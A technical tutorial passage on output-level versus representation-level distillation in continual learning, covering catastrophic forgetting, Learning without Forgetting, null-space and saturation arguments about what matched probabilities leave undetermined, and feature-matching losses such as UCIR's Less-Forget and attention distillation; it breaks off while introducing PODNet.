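# Output-level and representation-level distillation in continual learning

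## Continual learning and the two places to apply distillation

Continual learning means training one model on data that arrive in stages. A network learns to recognise one set of objects, then another, and at each stage most or all of the earlier data are unavailable. Retraining from scratch on all the data would avoid this difficulty, but it takes more computation with every stage, and sometimes the old data belong to someone else or no longer exist.

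Ordinary training handles this badly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error on the current examples. As Lesort (2020) explains in *Continual Learning*, the procedure assumes that the distribution of the data stays fixed. When the distribution changes, training on the new examples overwrites what the weights already encode. The error on cows and horses does not reflect how well the same weights still separate cats from dogs. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) note in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* that McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) are usually credited with discovering it.

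How severe forgetting looks depends on the test. Suppose a network learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses. In a task-incremental test, the network is told which task each image belongs to, so for a photo of a cat it only has to decide between cat and dog. In a class-incremental test, it must choose among all four animals, which includes telling cats from cows, a pair that never appeared together in training. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, drew this distinction and added a domain-incremental setting, where the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as when a driving system meets new weather. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten groups of ten classes and trained a network on the groups one after another with no protection against forgetting. Average accuracy at the end was 61.4% in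 the task-incremental setting and 7.7% in the class-incremental one. Training on all the groups at once gave 78.8% in the task-incremental setting and 49.8% in the class-incremental one.

The most direct remedy is replay, which stores a small number of old examples and mixes them into the training on each new task. With 100 stored images per class, replay raised the class-incremental figure in the same experiment to 37.6%. Some variants avoid storing real examples by training a second network to generate imitations. Replay may also do more than prevent forgetting. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, stored a copy of the network after every stage and combined the features of all the copies, so that nothing already learned could disappear. The combination still performed worse than a network that kept training on all the data so far. They attribute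 the gap to the benefit of seeing old and new examples together, which replay partly restores and distillation does not.

Distillation needs no old examples. It preserves what the old network learned by training the new network to match either the old network's outputs or its internal representations.

### Features, logits and probabilities

An image classifier passes its input $x$ through a stack of layers. The last layer before the output produces a list of numbers $h$, the features or representation of that input. A final linear layer, the head, turns the features into one raw score per class:

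$$z = Wh + b$$

These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one, with a temperature $T$ that controls how sharply the largest logit dominates:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution and make the small probabilities easier to see.

In continual learning the frozen copy of the model saved before the new task goes by the name of teacher, and the copy that goes on training is the student. A common measure of how far the student's probabilities $q$ have moved from the teacher's probabilities $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

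$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take one photograph of a cat and three classes:

| | Cat | Dog | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's logits | 4 | 0 | 2 |
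| Student's probabilities, $T=1$ | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| Student's probabilities, $T=2$ | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |

Both models assign "cat" the same probability, so a loss computed from the correct label alone is the same for both. But the student has swapped the teacher's ranking of the wrong answers, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.20 at $T=1$ and 0.15 at $T=2$.

### From compression to a guard against forgetting

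Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large model, or a group of models whose predictions are combined, into a small one that takes little computation to run. Their method uses the probabilities that the large model gives to wrong answers. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The ratios between such probabilities contain information about how the large model generalises, which a label alone does not provide. So they trained the small model to match the large model's softened probabilities, usually alongside the true labels. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities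 at $T=20$.

The gradients from the softened targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$ as the temperature $T$ rises, so Hinton and colleagues multiplied that part of the loss by $T^2$ to keep its weight steady when the temperature changes. They also showed that at very high temperatures, with the logits centred on zero for each example, the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' logits. Matching logits and matching softened probabilities are therefore closely related, and both count as output-level distillation.

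One of their side experiments bears directly on forgetting. They removed every example of the digit 3 from the data used to train the small model, and it misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised only the head's bias for class 3, it missed just 14. The small model had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large model assigned to "3" on pictures of other digits. A network's outputs on examples of other classes can evidently carry much information about a missing class.

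Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, relied on the same possibility for a different purpose. Their method, usually shortened to LwF, replaces the large model with the network's own earlier self and uses only images from the new task. They divided the network's weights into shared layers $\theta_s$, the head for the old task $\theta_o$ and a new head $\theta_n$. The procedure runs as follows:

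1. Freeze a copy of the trained network. This is the teacher.
2. Run each new-task image through the teacher and record the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. If the old task was recognising everyday objects and the new one is telling bird species apart, the record consists of the everyday-object probabilities for pictures of birds.
3. Add output units for the new classes, with random weights. Train only these until they settle, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Li and Hoiem found this warm-up helpful but not essential to LwF.
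4. Train all the weights together. Each new image now passes through the student, whose old head should reproduce the teacher's record and whose new head should give the correct new label.

The combined loss for an image $x$ with new label $y$ is

$$L = \lambda_o L_{\text{old}} + L_{\text{new}} + R$$

where

$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old classes}} p_i^{(T)}(x)\,\ln q_i^{(T)}(x), \qquad L_{\text{new}} = -\ln q_y(x)$$

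Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, and $R$ is a small penalty on large weights. Li and Hoiem chose $T=2$ by a search on held-out data and mostly set $\lambda_o$ to 1; a larger value gives the old task more weight relative to the new one. The old-task term is a cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the teacher's probabilities. Since the teacher is frozen, that entropy is constant, so the cross-entropy and the KL divergence give the student the same gradients.

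Current class-incremental methods often keep this structure and add replay. In *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) treat logit matching as the canonical form of distillation in the field, write it as a KL divergence with the $T^2$ factor, and note that most such methods also store a few old examples. Preserving the distinctions among old classes does not teach the network to tell an old class from a new one, which may be why these methods add replay. In the comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, LwF alone came within a fraction of a point of joint training in the task-incremental test on CIFAR-100, but reached only 25.6% in the class-incremental test.

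Another weakness of LwF is that it matches the old outputs only on new inputs. When Li and Hoiem added a new task that used photographs to an AlexNet network, accuracy on the old task was 0.3 to 2.3 points lower than with joint training on the old images. The gap was 7.2 points when the old task was ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the new task was handwritten digits. Matching the old outputs on digits is weak evidence that the network will still classify photographs as it did before.

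### Where a feature loss attaches

The two models process an input along parallel tracks:

input → shared layers → features → head → logits → softmax → probabilities

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) compares the outputs of the old and new networks. The gradient of its distillation loss reaches the shared layers only through the head, so it corrects a change in the features only when that change affects the outputs for the old tasks. Since many different feature vectors can produce the same outputs, some changes in the features go uncorrected.

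A representation-level loss compares the tracks further to the left. In its simplest form it penalises the distance between the two feature vectors for the same input:

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \lVert h_{\text{teacher}}(x) - h_{\text{student}}(x) \rVert^2$$

The frozen copy, the new-task inputs and the ordinary loss on the new labels can all stay the same. Li and Hoiem compared their method with one of this kind, Less Forgetting Learning, also from 2016. It discourages the shared representation from changing and leaves the old head untouched, on the argument that the boundaries between the old classes should stay where they are. The loss can also be applied to earlier layers. Relational distillation matches the similarities between examples instead of the feature vectors themselves.

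### Changed features and lost features

To compare how much each kind of matching preserves, researchers need to examine the features without going through the old head. They mostly use two methods for this.

A linear probe is a new linear head trained on a network's frozen features. After the network has learned later tasks, the experimenter trains the probe on the old task's labelled data and measures its accuracy on test images. This accuracy indicates how much information about the old classes a linear classifier can still extract from the features. Training the probe requires old data, which a deployed continual learner may not have, so a good score shows that the information is present but not that the network can use it unaided.

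Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of features directly and needs no labels. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks, put the features into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column. In the linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

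where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect the formula asks whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used of its kind. Rotating all the features, or rescaling them by a common factor, leaves it unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others generally changes it.

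These measures can give different results because they respond to different things. Representation drift is any change in the features of a fixed input during training. Feature forgetting is the loss of information about an old task that a newly trained head could have read from the features. Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give an example of drift without forgetting. If the order of the features is shuffled, each weight in the old head multiplies the wrong number, so accuracy on the old task collapses. But the features still contain the same information, and a new head would recover all of it. CKA would not change either, since a shuffle is a kind of rotation and rotations don't affect CKA. Stretching one direction a hundredfold could lower CKA sharply, even though a linear probe would in principle lose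 nothing. CKA can also stay high after a faint but useful distinction has vanished, because it gives most weight to the directions in which features vary most.

Real networks usually show a mixture. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained a mid-sized image network on ten successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first group fell from 54.8% to zero, and the main directions of variation in the features turned by 79 degrees on average. A new head on the frozen features brought accuracy back to 41.5%, about three quarters of the original. This is one small experiment, and its figures are rough, since a separate linear probe on the last features gave 46.8%. The old head's failure plainly overstated the loss, but the recovery doesn't prove that the network remembered the first group, because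 a new head can also use general features learned from the later groups.

LwF keeps the old head working, but whether this preserves the network's knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. Hinton and colleagues proposed viewing a model's knowledge as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". On that view, a student that reproduces the teacher's outputs on every relevant input has kept all of the teacher's knowledge by definition. Li and Hoiem hoped to preserve more than outputs, and presented output matching as a direct way to retain the important structures that tasks share. Features can contain information that the old outputs don't reflect, including distinctions that no old label required but a later task might need. A student could therefore reproduce the old outputs and still lose some of this information.

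## What equal probabilities leave undetermined inside a network

Because the head is linear, linear algebra shows exactly how much the last layer's features can change without changing the probabilities.

### Changes that never reach the logits

The head computes $z = Wh + b$. Suppose training shifts the features of some input from $h$ to $h+n$, and that $Wn = 0$. Then

$$W(h+n) + b = Wh + Wn + b = Wh + b$$

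Let $W$ be the weight matrix of the output layer. Adding any vector $n$ in the null space of $W$ to the layer's input features leaves the logits unchanged, and therefore also the probabilities at every temperature.

Take three features, two classes and a head that uses only the first two features, with no bias:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The feature vectors $(2,1,5)$ and $(2,1,0)$ both give logits of 2 and 1, and probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269, because the classifier gives the third feature zero weight. That feature might record whether the photograph was taken indoors, which never mattered for the old labels. If the student sets it to zero for every image, the last hidden layer loses that information. A linear probe for indoor scenes would then do no better than chance, while the output-level loss stayed at zero.

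The softmax adds a little more freedom, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The feature vector $(3,2,0)$ gives logits of 3 and 2, and again probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. So matching the probabilities constrains only one of the three directions, the difference between the first two features. With $C$ classes, the probabilities depend on $C-1$ differences between logits, so matching them constrains at most $C-1$ directions in the features. A network with 512 features and 10 old classes has at most 9 constrained directions and at least 503 free ones. Matching the logits themselves raises the limit from 9 to 10.

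In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for language models and other networks with the same kind of output layer. They project the features onto the subspace that contributes to the logits, and call the dimension of that subspace the model's effective complexity. Two models that assign identical probabilities have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map relates their projected features. The probabilities do not determine the features outside this subspace, or even the number of features. In one of their examples, a model with three-dimensional features assigns the same probabilities as a model with two-dimensional features, because the weight vectors in the larger model's head all lie in a plane.

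LwF allows a further kind of change, because it trains the old head together with the shared layers. The student can double a feature and halve the weights that the head applies to it. In general, for any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(WQ^{-1})(Qh) = Wh$$

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much hidden features can vary without changing the output in two-layer linear networks, where the hidden features are $W_1x$ and the output is $W_2W_1x$. They derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task with the lowest possible error, and found that these solutions allow nearly any arrangement of the hidden features. For a task that places items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden features in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct. They also took a random walk through the set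 of solutions, during which the hidden features changed continuously and the output stayed the same.

Multiplying the features by an invertible matrix need not do harm, since a linear probe could still read the same information. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) makes the related point that a squared-error or cosine loss on the features penalises a pure rotation, even though the network's function stays the same if the head changes to match. Changes in the null space are more serious for forgetting, since they can erase information permanently.

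### What the distillation gradient can and cannot correct

One might hope that output matching would at least pull the features back towards the teacher's once they had moved. The gradient shows how far it can. Write $p$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q$ for the student's, at $T=1$. Up to a constant, the distillation loss is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i, \qquad \ln q_i = z_i - \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

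Differentiating with respect to one logit $z_k$ gives $-p_k + q_k\sum_i p_i$, and since the teacher's probabilities sum to one, this is $q_k - p_k$. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the same error term when they analyse how fine-tuning shifts a language model's behaviour. Because $z = Wh + b$, the chain rule then gives the gradient on the features:

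$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = W^{\top}(q - p)$$

A different temperature rescales this expression and changes the two sets of probabilities, but $W^{\top}$ stays in front. For any $n$ in the null space,

$$n^{\top}W^{\top}(q-p) = (Wn)^{\top}(q-p) = 0$$

so the gradient has no component along a free direction, however far the student has drifted along it.

In the three-feature example, let the teacher's features be $(2,1,5)$ and the student's $(2,2,0)$. The student gives each class a probability of 0.5, so the error is $(-0.231, 0.231)$ and the gradient on the features is $(-0.231, 0.231, 0)$. If gradient descent acted on the features directly, it would raise the first and lower the second until the features were $(2.5, 1.5, 0)$. The probabilities would then match the teacher's, 0.731 and 0.269, and the correction would stop. The third feature would still be zero, and the first two would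 still differ from the teacher's. A squared-error loss on the features would push all three toward the teacher's values.

Gradient descent updates weights, and one weight usually influences several features. A step that corrects the logits can therefore also shift the features along the free directions, but the loss does not push that shift towards the teacher's features.

Training on the new task can push the features systematically along the free directions. Let $V$ be the weight matrix for the new classes, $r$ the student's probabilities for them, and $y$ the one-hot vector for the correct label. By the same derivation, the gradient of the new-label loss with respect to the features is $V^{\top}(r-y)$, and nothing keeps the rows of $V$ out of the null space of $W$. At initialization they lie mostly inside it, because a random weight vector over 512 features has on average at least 503/512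 of its squared length, about 98%, in the directions that ten old classes leave free.

Suppose the two new classes have weights $(0,0,1)$ and $(0,0,-1)$, and an image of the second of these classes has features $(2,1,5)$. The new logits are 5 and −5, so the student is almost certain of the wrong answer. The error is very nearly $(1,-1)$, and the gradient on the features is very nearly $(0,0,2)$. Gradient descent lowers the third feature from 5 to below zero. The old classes keep their probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269 throughout, so the distillation loss does not change. The penalty on large weights could also change the features, since it shrinks the weights that produce any feature no loss preserves.

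### Differences that confident predictions hide

Some changes alter the logits but barely change the probabilities. If the teacher's logits for two classes are 10 and 0, and the student's are 20 and 0, both models are practically certain of the first class. Doubling the student's features could cause this difference. The KL divergence between the models is about 0.0004 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gradient that should correct the change is about 0.00005 in magnitude on each logit, which is tiny compared with the gradient from an ordinary error on a new label.

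Raising the temperature brings the difference back into view:

| Temperature | Teacher's probability for class 1 | Student's probability for class 1 | KL divergence | KL divergence × $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 1.00000 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.99995 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.083 | 8.3 |

The last column includes Hinton and colleagues' $T^2$ factor. As $T$ grows, the values in this column level off at 12.5, a quarter of the squared distance between the two sets of logits after centring each on zero. This is their high-temperature limit, in which distillation becomes logit matching. A loss on the logits themselves matches them directly, whatever the probabilities are. LwF's usual $T=2$ recovers only a small part of the signal in this example.

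Saturation also makes the KL divergence less sensitive to the ranking of the wrong answers. In the earlier table for the cat photograph, the student swapped "dog" and "rabbit" and the KL divergence was 0.20. If the logit for "cat" had been 20 in both models instead of 4, the same swap would have produced a KL divergence of about 0.00000003, even though the change in the features could have been the same. Raising the temperature or matching the logits directly corrects this if the difference reaches the logits, but neither method constrains feature differences in the null space.

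### Other inputs and earlier layers

The discussion so far covers only inputs on which the student and teacher match, and LwF matches them only on images from the new task. Suppose every new image has a black border, with pixel values of zero. The first-layer weights attached to those pixels could then take any values without changing the outputs during training, but changing them would alter the outputs for an old photograph that fills the frame. Braun and colleagues' formulas represent this freedom with an arbitrary matrix acting on input directions that never occur in the data.

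Fixing the last features on every input would still leave the earlier features undetermined, because the same argument applies to the layer before. The earlier features can change in any direction that the later weights cancel, or the earlier and later weights can change together in ways that offset each other. For example, many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out changes the unit's activation but leaves everything after it the same.

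*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, and the other was trained by gradient descent to draw the same image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running a network over all the pixels shows its behaviour on every possible input, and the activations of each hidden unit also form a picture. The outputs match, but the hidden pictures look entirely different. In the network trained by gradient descent, parts of what should be a single concept appear in separate places, mixed with unrelated concepts. Varying one weight at a time changed the image in more meaningful ways in the evolved network.

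This difference exists between two real networks, but they came from very different procedures, and neither started as a copy of the other. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same disorder may hamper continual learning in large models, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Why "equal" and "nearly equal" differ

With enough classes, matching probabilities can constrain the last layer considerably. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, using models that compute each logit as the product of a feature vector $h(x)$ and a weight vector $w_y$ for class $y$. They assume diversity, meaning that the features and the differences between the classes' weight vectors each span the whole feature space. With $M$ features, this requires at least $M+1$ classes, so a model with 512 features and 10 classes does not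 meet the condition.

An established theorem, which they restate and prove, says that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities on every input, an invertible linear map relates their features. The proof is short. Pick a reference class 0. The log-ratio of two probabilities is

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(0\mid x)} = h(x)^{\top}(w_y - w_0)$$

Choose $M$ classes whose difference vectors $w_y - w_0$ are linearly independent and make them the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ the matching matrix for the other model. Equal probabilities mean that $L^{\top}h = L'^{\top}h'$, and since $L$ is invertible,

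$$h = (L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top}h' = Ah'$$

Diversity also makes $A$ invertible, so if a linear probe can recover something from one model's features, another linear probe can recover it from the other's. Exact matching therefore rules out feature forgetting in the last layer on the inputs that the theorem covers.

Training never reaches exact equality, and the guarantee no longer holds when the probabilities differ even slightly. Nielsen and colleagues' main negative result, Theorem 3.1, is that for any KL divergence above zero, however small, two models can be at least that close and still have features that are not related by any linear map.

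The construction relies on saturation. In a plane of two features, four classes have weight vectors of equal length that point right, up, left and down. The features of cat images cluster on the right, dogs at the top, cars on the left and lorries at the bottom. The second model swaps the weight vectors for "car" and "lorry" and moves those two clusters with them. Every image keeps the same angle to its class's weight vector, so both models prefer the same answers. But no linear map turns the first model's features into the second's, because a linear map that keeps cats on the right and dogs at the top leaves the whole plane unchanged, so it can't move the cars from the left to the bottom.

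As all the weight vectors get longer, the KL divergence goes to zero. It multiplies the probability of the wrong classes by the disagreement in their log-probabilities, and the probability falls exponentially while the disagreement grows only in proportion to the length. For an image in the middle of the cat cluster, with a feature vector of length 1, the divergence is 0.12 when the weight vectors have length 1 and 0.00045 when they have length 10, although the features are the same in both cases.

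Nielsen and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and measured how closely a linear map could relate the features. The mean canonical correlation in the table is 1 when one set of features is a linear transformation of the other and near 0 when the two have no linear relation.

| Length of the weight vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
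| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, but the features remain as unrelated as before. As a corollary, two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss on their labels even though no linear map relates their features.

They also looked for the effect in trained networks, training an 18-layer image network more than once on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They limited its last layer to two features so that they could plot the result. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of features was only 0.55. The rearrangement resembles the one in the proof, but the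 KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. The experiment therefore shows only that models with similar performance can have different features. Two features is also unusually few for ten classes.

### Measures of closeness that do constrain the features

KL divergence weights each disagreement by the probability of the class. Nielsen and colleagues propose a distance that uses log-probabilities instead, so unlikely classes count as much as likely ones. For each class, it scales the two models' log-probabilities by how much each model's log-ratios vary, then measures how much the difference varies from input to input. It also makes a similar comparison across classes for each input and keeps the largest value. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the features, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$. In the simulation above, the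 distance stayed at about 1.32 in every row while the KL divergence vanished.

The guarantee is loose and is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two features and about 0.001 for 512. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply.

A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure, the root mean squared difference between the two models' centred logits. A small logit distance implies features that are close to linearly related, provided the logits vary enough along every feature direction. KL divergence can control the logit distance too, but only when every probability in both models stays above some floor $\tau$:

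$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}$$

With 100 classes, the probability floor $\tau$ cannot exceed 0.01, and at that value the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 8,500. A KL divergence of 0.001 then guarantees only that the mean squared logit distance is below 8.5. With a floor of one in a million, the same divergence guarantees only that this distance is below about 760,000. The proof also shows that the dependence on $\tau$ cannot be improved much.

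Their distillation experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They used synthetic pictures of birds in 33 classes, each with one of 33 attributes such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both the class and the attribute. Students learned from the teacher's class outputs alone, and linear probes tested whether the students' representations contained the attribute.

| | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
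|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give about 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence was the best of the four at predicting the class, but its features retained almost no information about the attribute. There were only 10 features for 33 classes, so the null space of the head does not explain this loss of information. On CIFAR-100 the gap was in the same direction but smaller, with a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 for the KL student and about 0.77 for the logit students.

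Two details limit how far this result applies to continual learning. On the bird images, the logit students also finished with a lower KL divergence than the student trained to minimise it, so part of the gap may come from the KL loss converging slowly rather than from what it permits at its minimum. Nielsen and colleagues also define the KL loss without a temperature, which leaves open how much softened probabilities would have recovered. They mention a drawback of matching logits too, which is that a teacher's logits for absurd answers may be mostly noise that a closely matched student will copy.

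### How much of the freedom training uses

These proofs establish that certain pairs of models exist, but not how often training produces them. Both models in Theorem 3.1 are built by hand, and Braun and colleagues selected the elephant. There are several reasons to expect a real student's internal representations to vary less than the theorems allow.

Large language models have far more output tokens than features. As Nielsen and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper, GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many times the width of its feature vectors, so the diversity condition is easy to satisfy and the last layer's null space normally disappears. The argument about 503 free directions therefore doesn't normally apply to these models. Saturation is still a problem, and may be worse for text, because only a few of the 50,000 tokens are plausible at most points in a sentence. The large vocabulary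 also doesn't settle what probabilities determine in earlier layers, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open theoretical problem.

Training may also favour some solutions over others. In Braun and colleagues' linear networks, requiring the smallest total squared weights fixes all the similarities between hidden features and leaves only rotations and reflections free. Robustness to noise in the weights also forces the features to reflect the task, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not. LwF's penalty on large weights pushes the total squared weights down, but the theorem covers only the exact minimum in a two-layer linear network. Greater width also seems to make solutions more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units on a synthetic classification task with two inputs, from 20 random seeds each. The wider networks were closer to one another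 in the new distance and had more similar features.

The strongest reply is specific to continual learning, where the student starts as a copy of its teacher. At the first step, its features match the teacher's in every layer and on every input, including along the free directions. The distillation loss and its gradient are both zero at that point, and the student moves along a free direction only if something pushes it there. In the black-border example, the border weights could take any value, but the gradient on a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so an input of zero leaves the weight where the teacher had it, apart from the effect of the penalty on weight size. Likewise, a copied student would have to move whole clusters past one another to reach the rearrangement in Theorem 3.1, and nothing in the distillation loss pushes it to do so. Two networks with separate random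 starts can settle into different arrangements, as in the CIFAR-10 runs. Experiments with language models that vary the starting weights are directly relevant here.

In continual learning, however, the new task usually does push the features to change. The loss on the new labels sends the gradient $V^{\top}(r-y)$ to the features at every step, and the output loss opposes only the part that changes the old outputs. How far the student moves depends on how well the existing features already serve the new classes. If they serve well, LwF's warm-up, which trains the new head first, can bring $r$ close to $y$ before the shared layers begin to change, so the gradient is weak from the start. If the new classes need features that the network doesn't yet have, the error stays large until the shared layers change, and much of that change can leave the old outputs unaffected. The layer-by-layer drift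 that researchers have measured under LwF therefore partly reflects how much the features had to change for the new task.

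## Losses that match features directly

A feature loss protects information that the old head ignores. In the three-feature example, it would pull the student's features $(2,1,0)$ back towards the teacher's $(2,1,5)$, even though the output loss is zero.

The new task may need the features to change. If a loss keeps every feature fixed, the network can learn little beyond a new head. The losses in use differ mainly in which feature changes they penalise.

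### Matching every activation, or only a direction

In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, an intermediate layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one learned pattern, and each cell of its grid shows how strongly the pattern appears at that place in the image. Write $A_{c,i,j}$ for the teacher's activation in channel $c$, row $i$ and column $j$, and $A'_{c,i,j}$ for the student's. The strictest loss compares them all:

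$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{c,i,j}\left(A_{c,i,j} - A'_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

A layer with 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid has 4,096 activations per image, so a loss that matches features directly imposes 4,096 conditions per image. Many of these conditions penalize changes that the next layer could easily undo.

*Learning a Unified Classifier Incrementally via Rebalancing* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2019) introduced UCIR, a method for class-incremental learning with a small store of old images. UCIR constrains only the direction of the final features. Because new images far outnumber old ones, training makes the new classes' weight vectors longer than those of the old classes, which biases the head toward new classes. To prevent this, UCIR scales every feature vector and every class's weight vector to length one, so that each class's score depends only on the angle between the two.

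Matching the old classes' scores would then preserve those angles. But the student could still rotate all the features and all the old weight vectors together, which changes no angle. So they froze the old weight vectors and matched the features themselves, with a loss they named Less-Forget:

$$L_{\text{LF}} = 1 - \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the teacher's and student's final features. The loss ranges from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions. It is 0.59 for the student with features $(2,1,0)$. For a student with features $(4,2,10)$ it is 0, because the loss ignores length. Hou and colleagues argue that ignoring length leaves the model more flexibility to fit new classes.

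The network first learned 50 CIFAR-100 classes, then the other 50 in ten phases, with 20 stored images per old class. Its final accuracy over all 100 classes was more than 6 points above that of iCaRL, an earlier method that combines output distillation with replay. The gain came partly from Less-Forget and partly from the length scaling and a further loss that separates stored old images from the new classes they most resemble.

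### Matching attention maps

Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Learning without Memorizing*, wanted a loss that would work with no stored images at all. They used Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image raise the score of a given class. For each new image, the method works as follows:

1. Find the old class to which the student gives the highest score.
2. For each channel of the last convolutional layer, compute the gradient of that class's score with respect to the channel's activations, and average it over the grid. This gives a weight $\alpha_c$.
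3. Add up the channels using these weights and replace negative values with zero, which leaves a single map, $Q_{i,j} = \max(0, \sum_c \alpha_c A_{c,i,j})$.
4. Do the same for the teacher with the same class, normalise the maps, and add up the absolute differences.

In one example, a picture of a dial telephone, the output-distillation loss was 0.09 whether the student's attention map covered the right region or had drifted to a wrong one, but the attention loss rose when the map drifted.

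The attention map reduces thousands of activations to one grid for one class, so two networks can produce the same map and still differ in many ways, including how high they score that class. Dhar and colleagues meant the attention loss to supplement output distillation, and it fails on its own. They trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes, ten at a time, and measured how often the correct class was among its top five predictions. After 60 classes, this was 97.2% with both losses and 26.8% with the attention loss alone.

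Later comparisons have been less favorable to the method. *Projected Latent Distillation for Data-Agnostic Consolidation in distributed continual learning* (Carta, Cossu and colleagues, 2024) lists results from an earlier survey in which it reached 70.4% on ten task-incremental groups of CIFAR-100 classes, against 76.6% for LwF. *D3Former* (2022) combines attention maps with a cosine loss on the features, but applies the map loss only to stored old images, because regions of new images that resemble an old class may be distractions. Leaving new images out of the map loss made training more stable.

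### Pooling in PODNet

In *PODNet*, Douillard, Cord and colleagues (2020) designed a loss for long runs in which each step adds only a few classes. It constrains the intermediate layers as well as the last one, but it pools (sums) the intermediate activations before comparing them. They defined a family of such losses, which differ in which activations they sum. The last column gives the number of sums for 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid.

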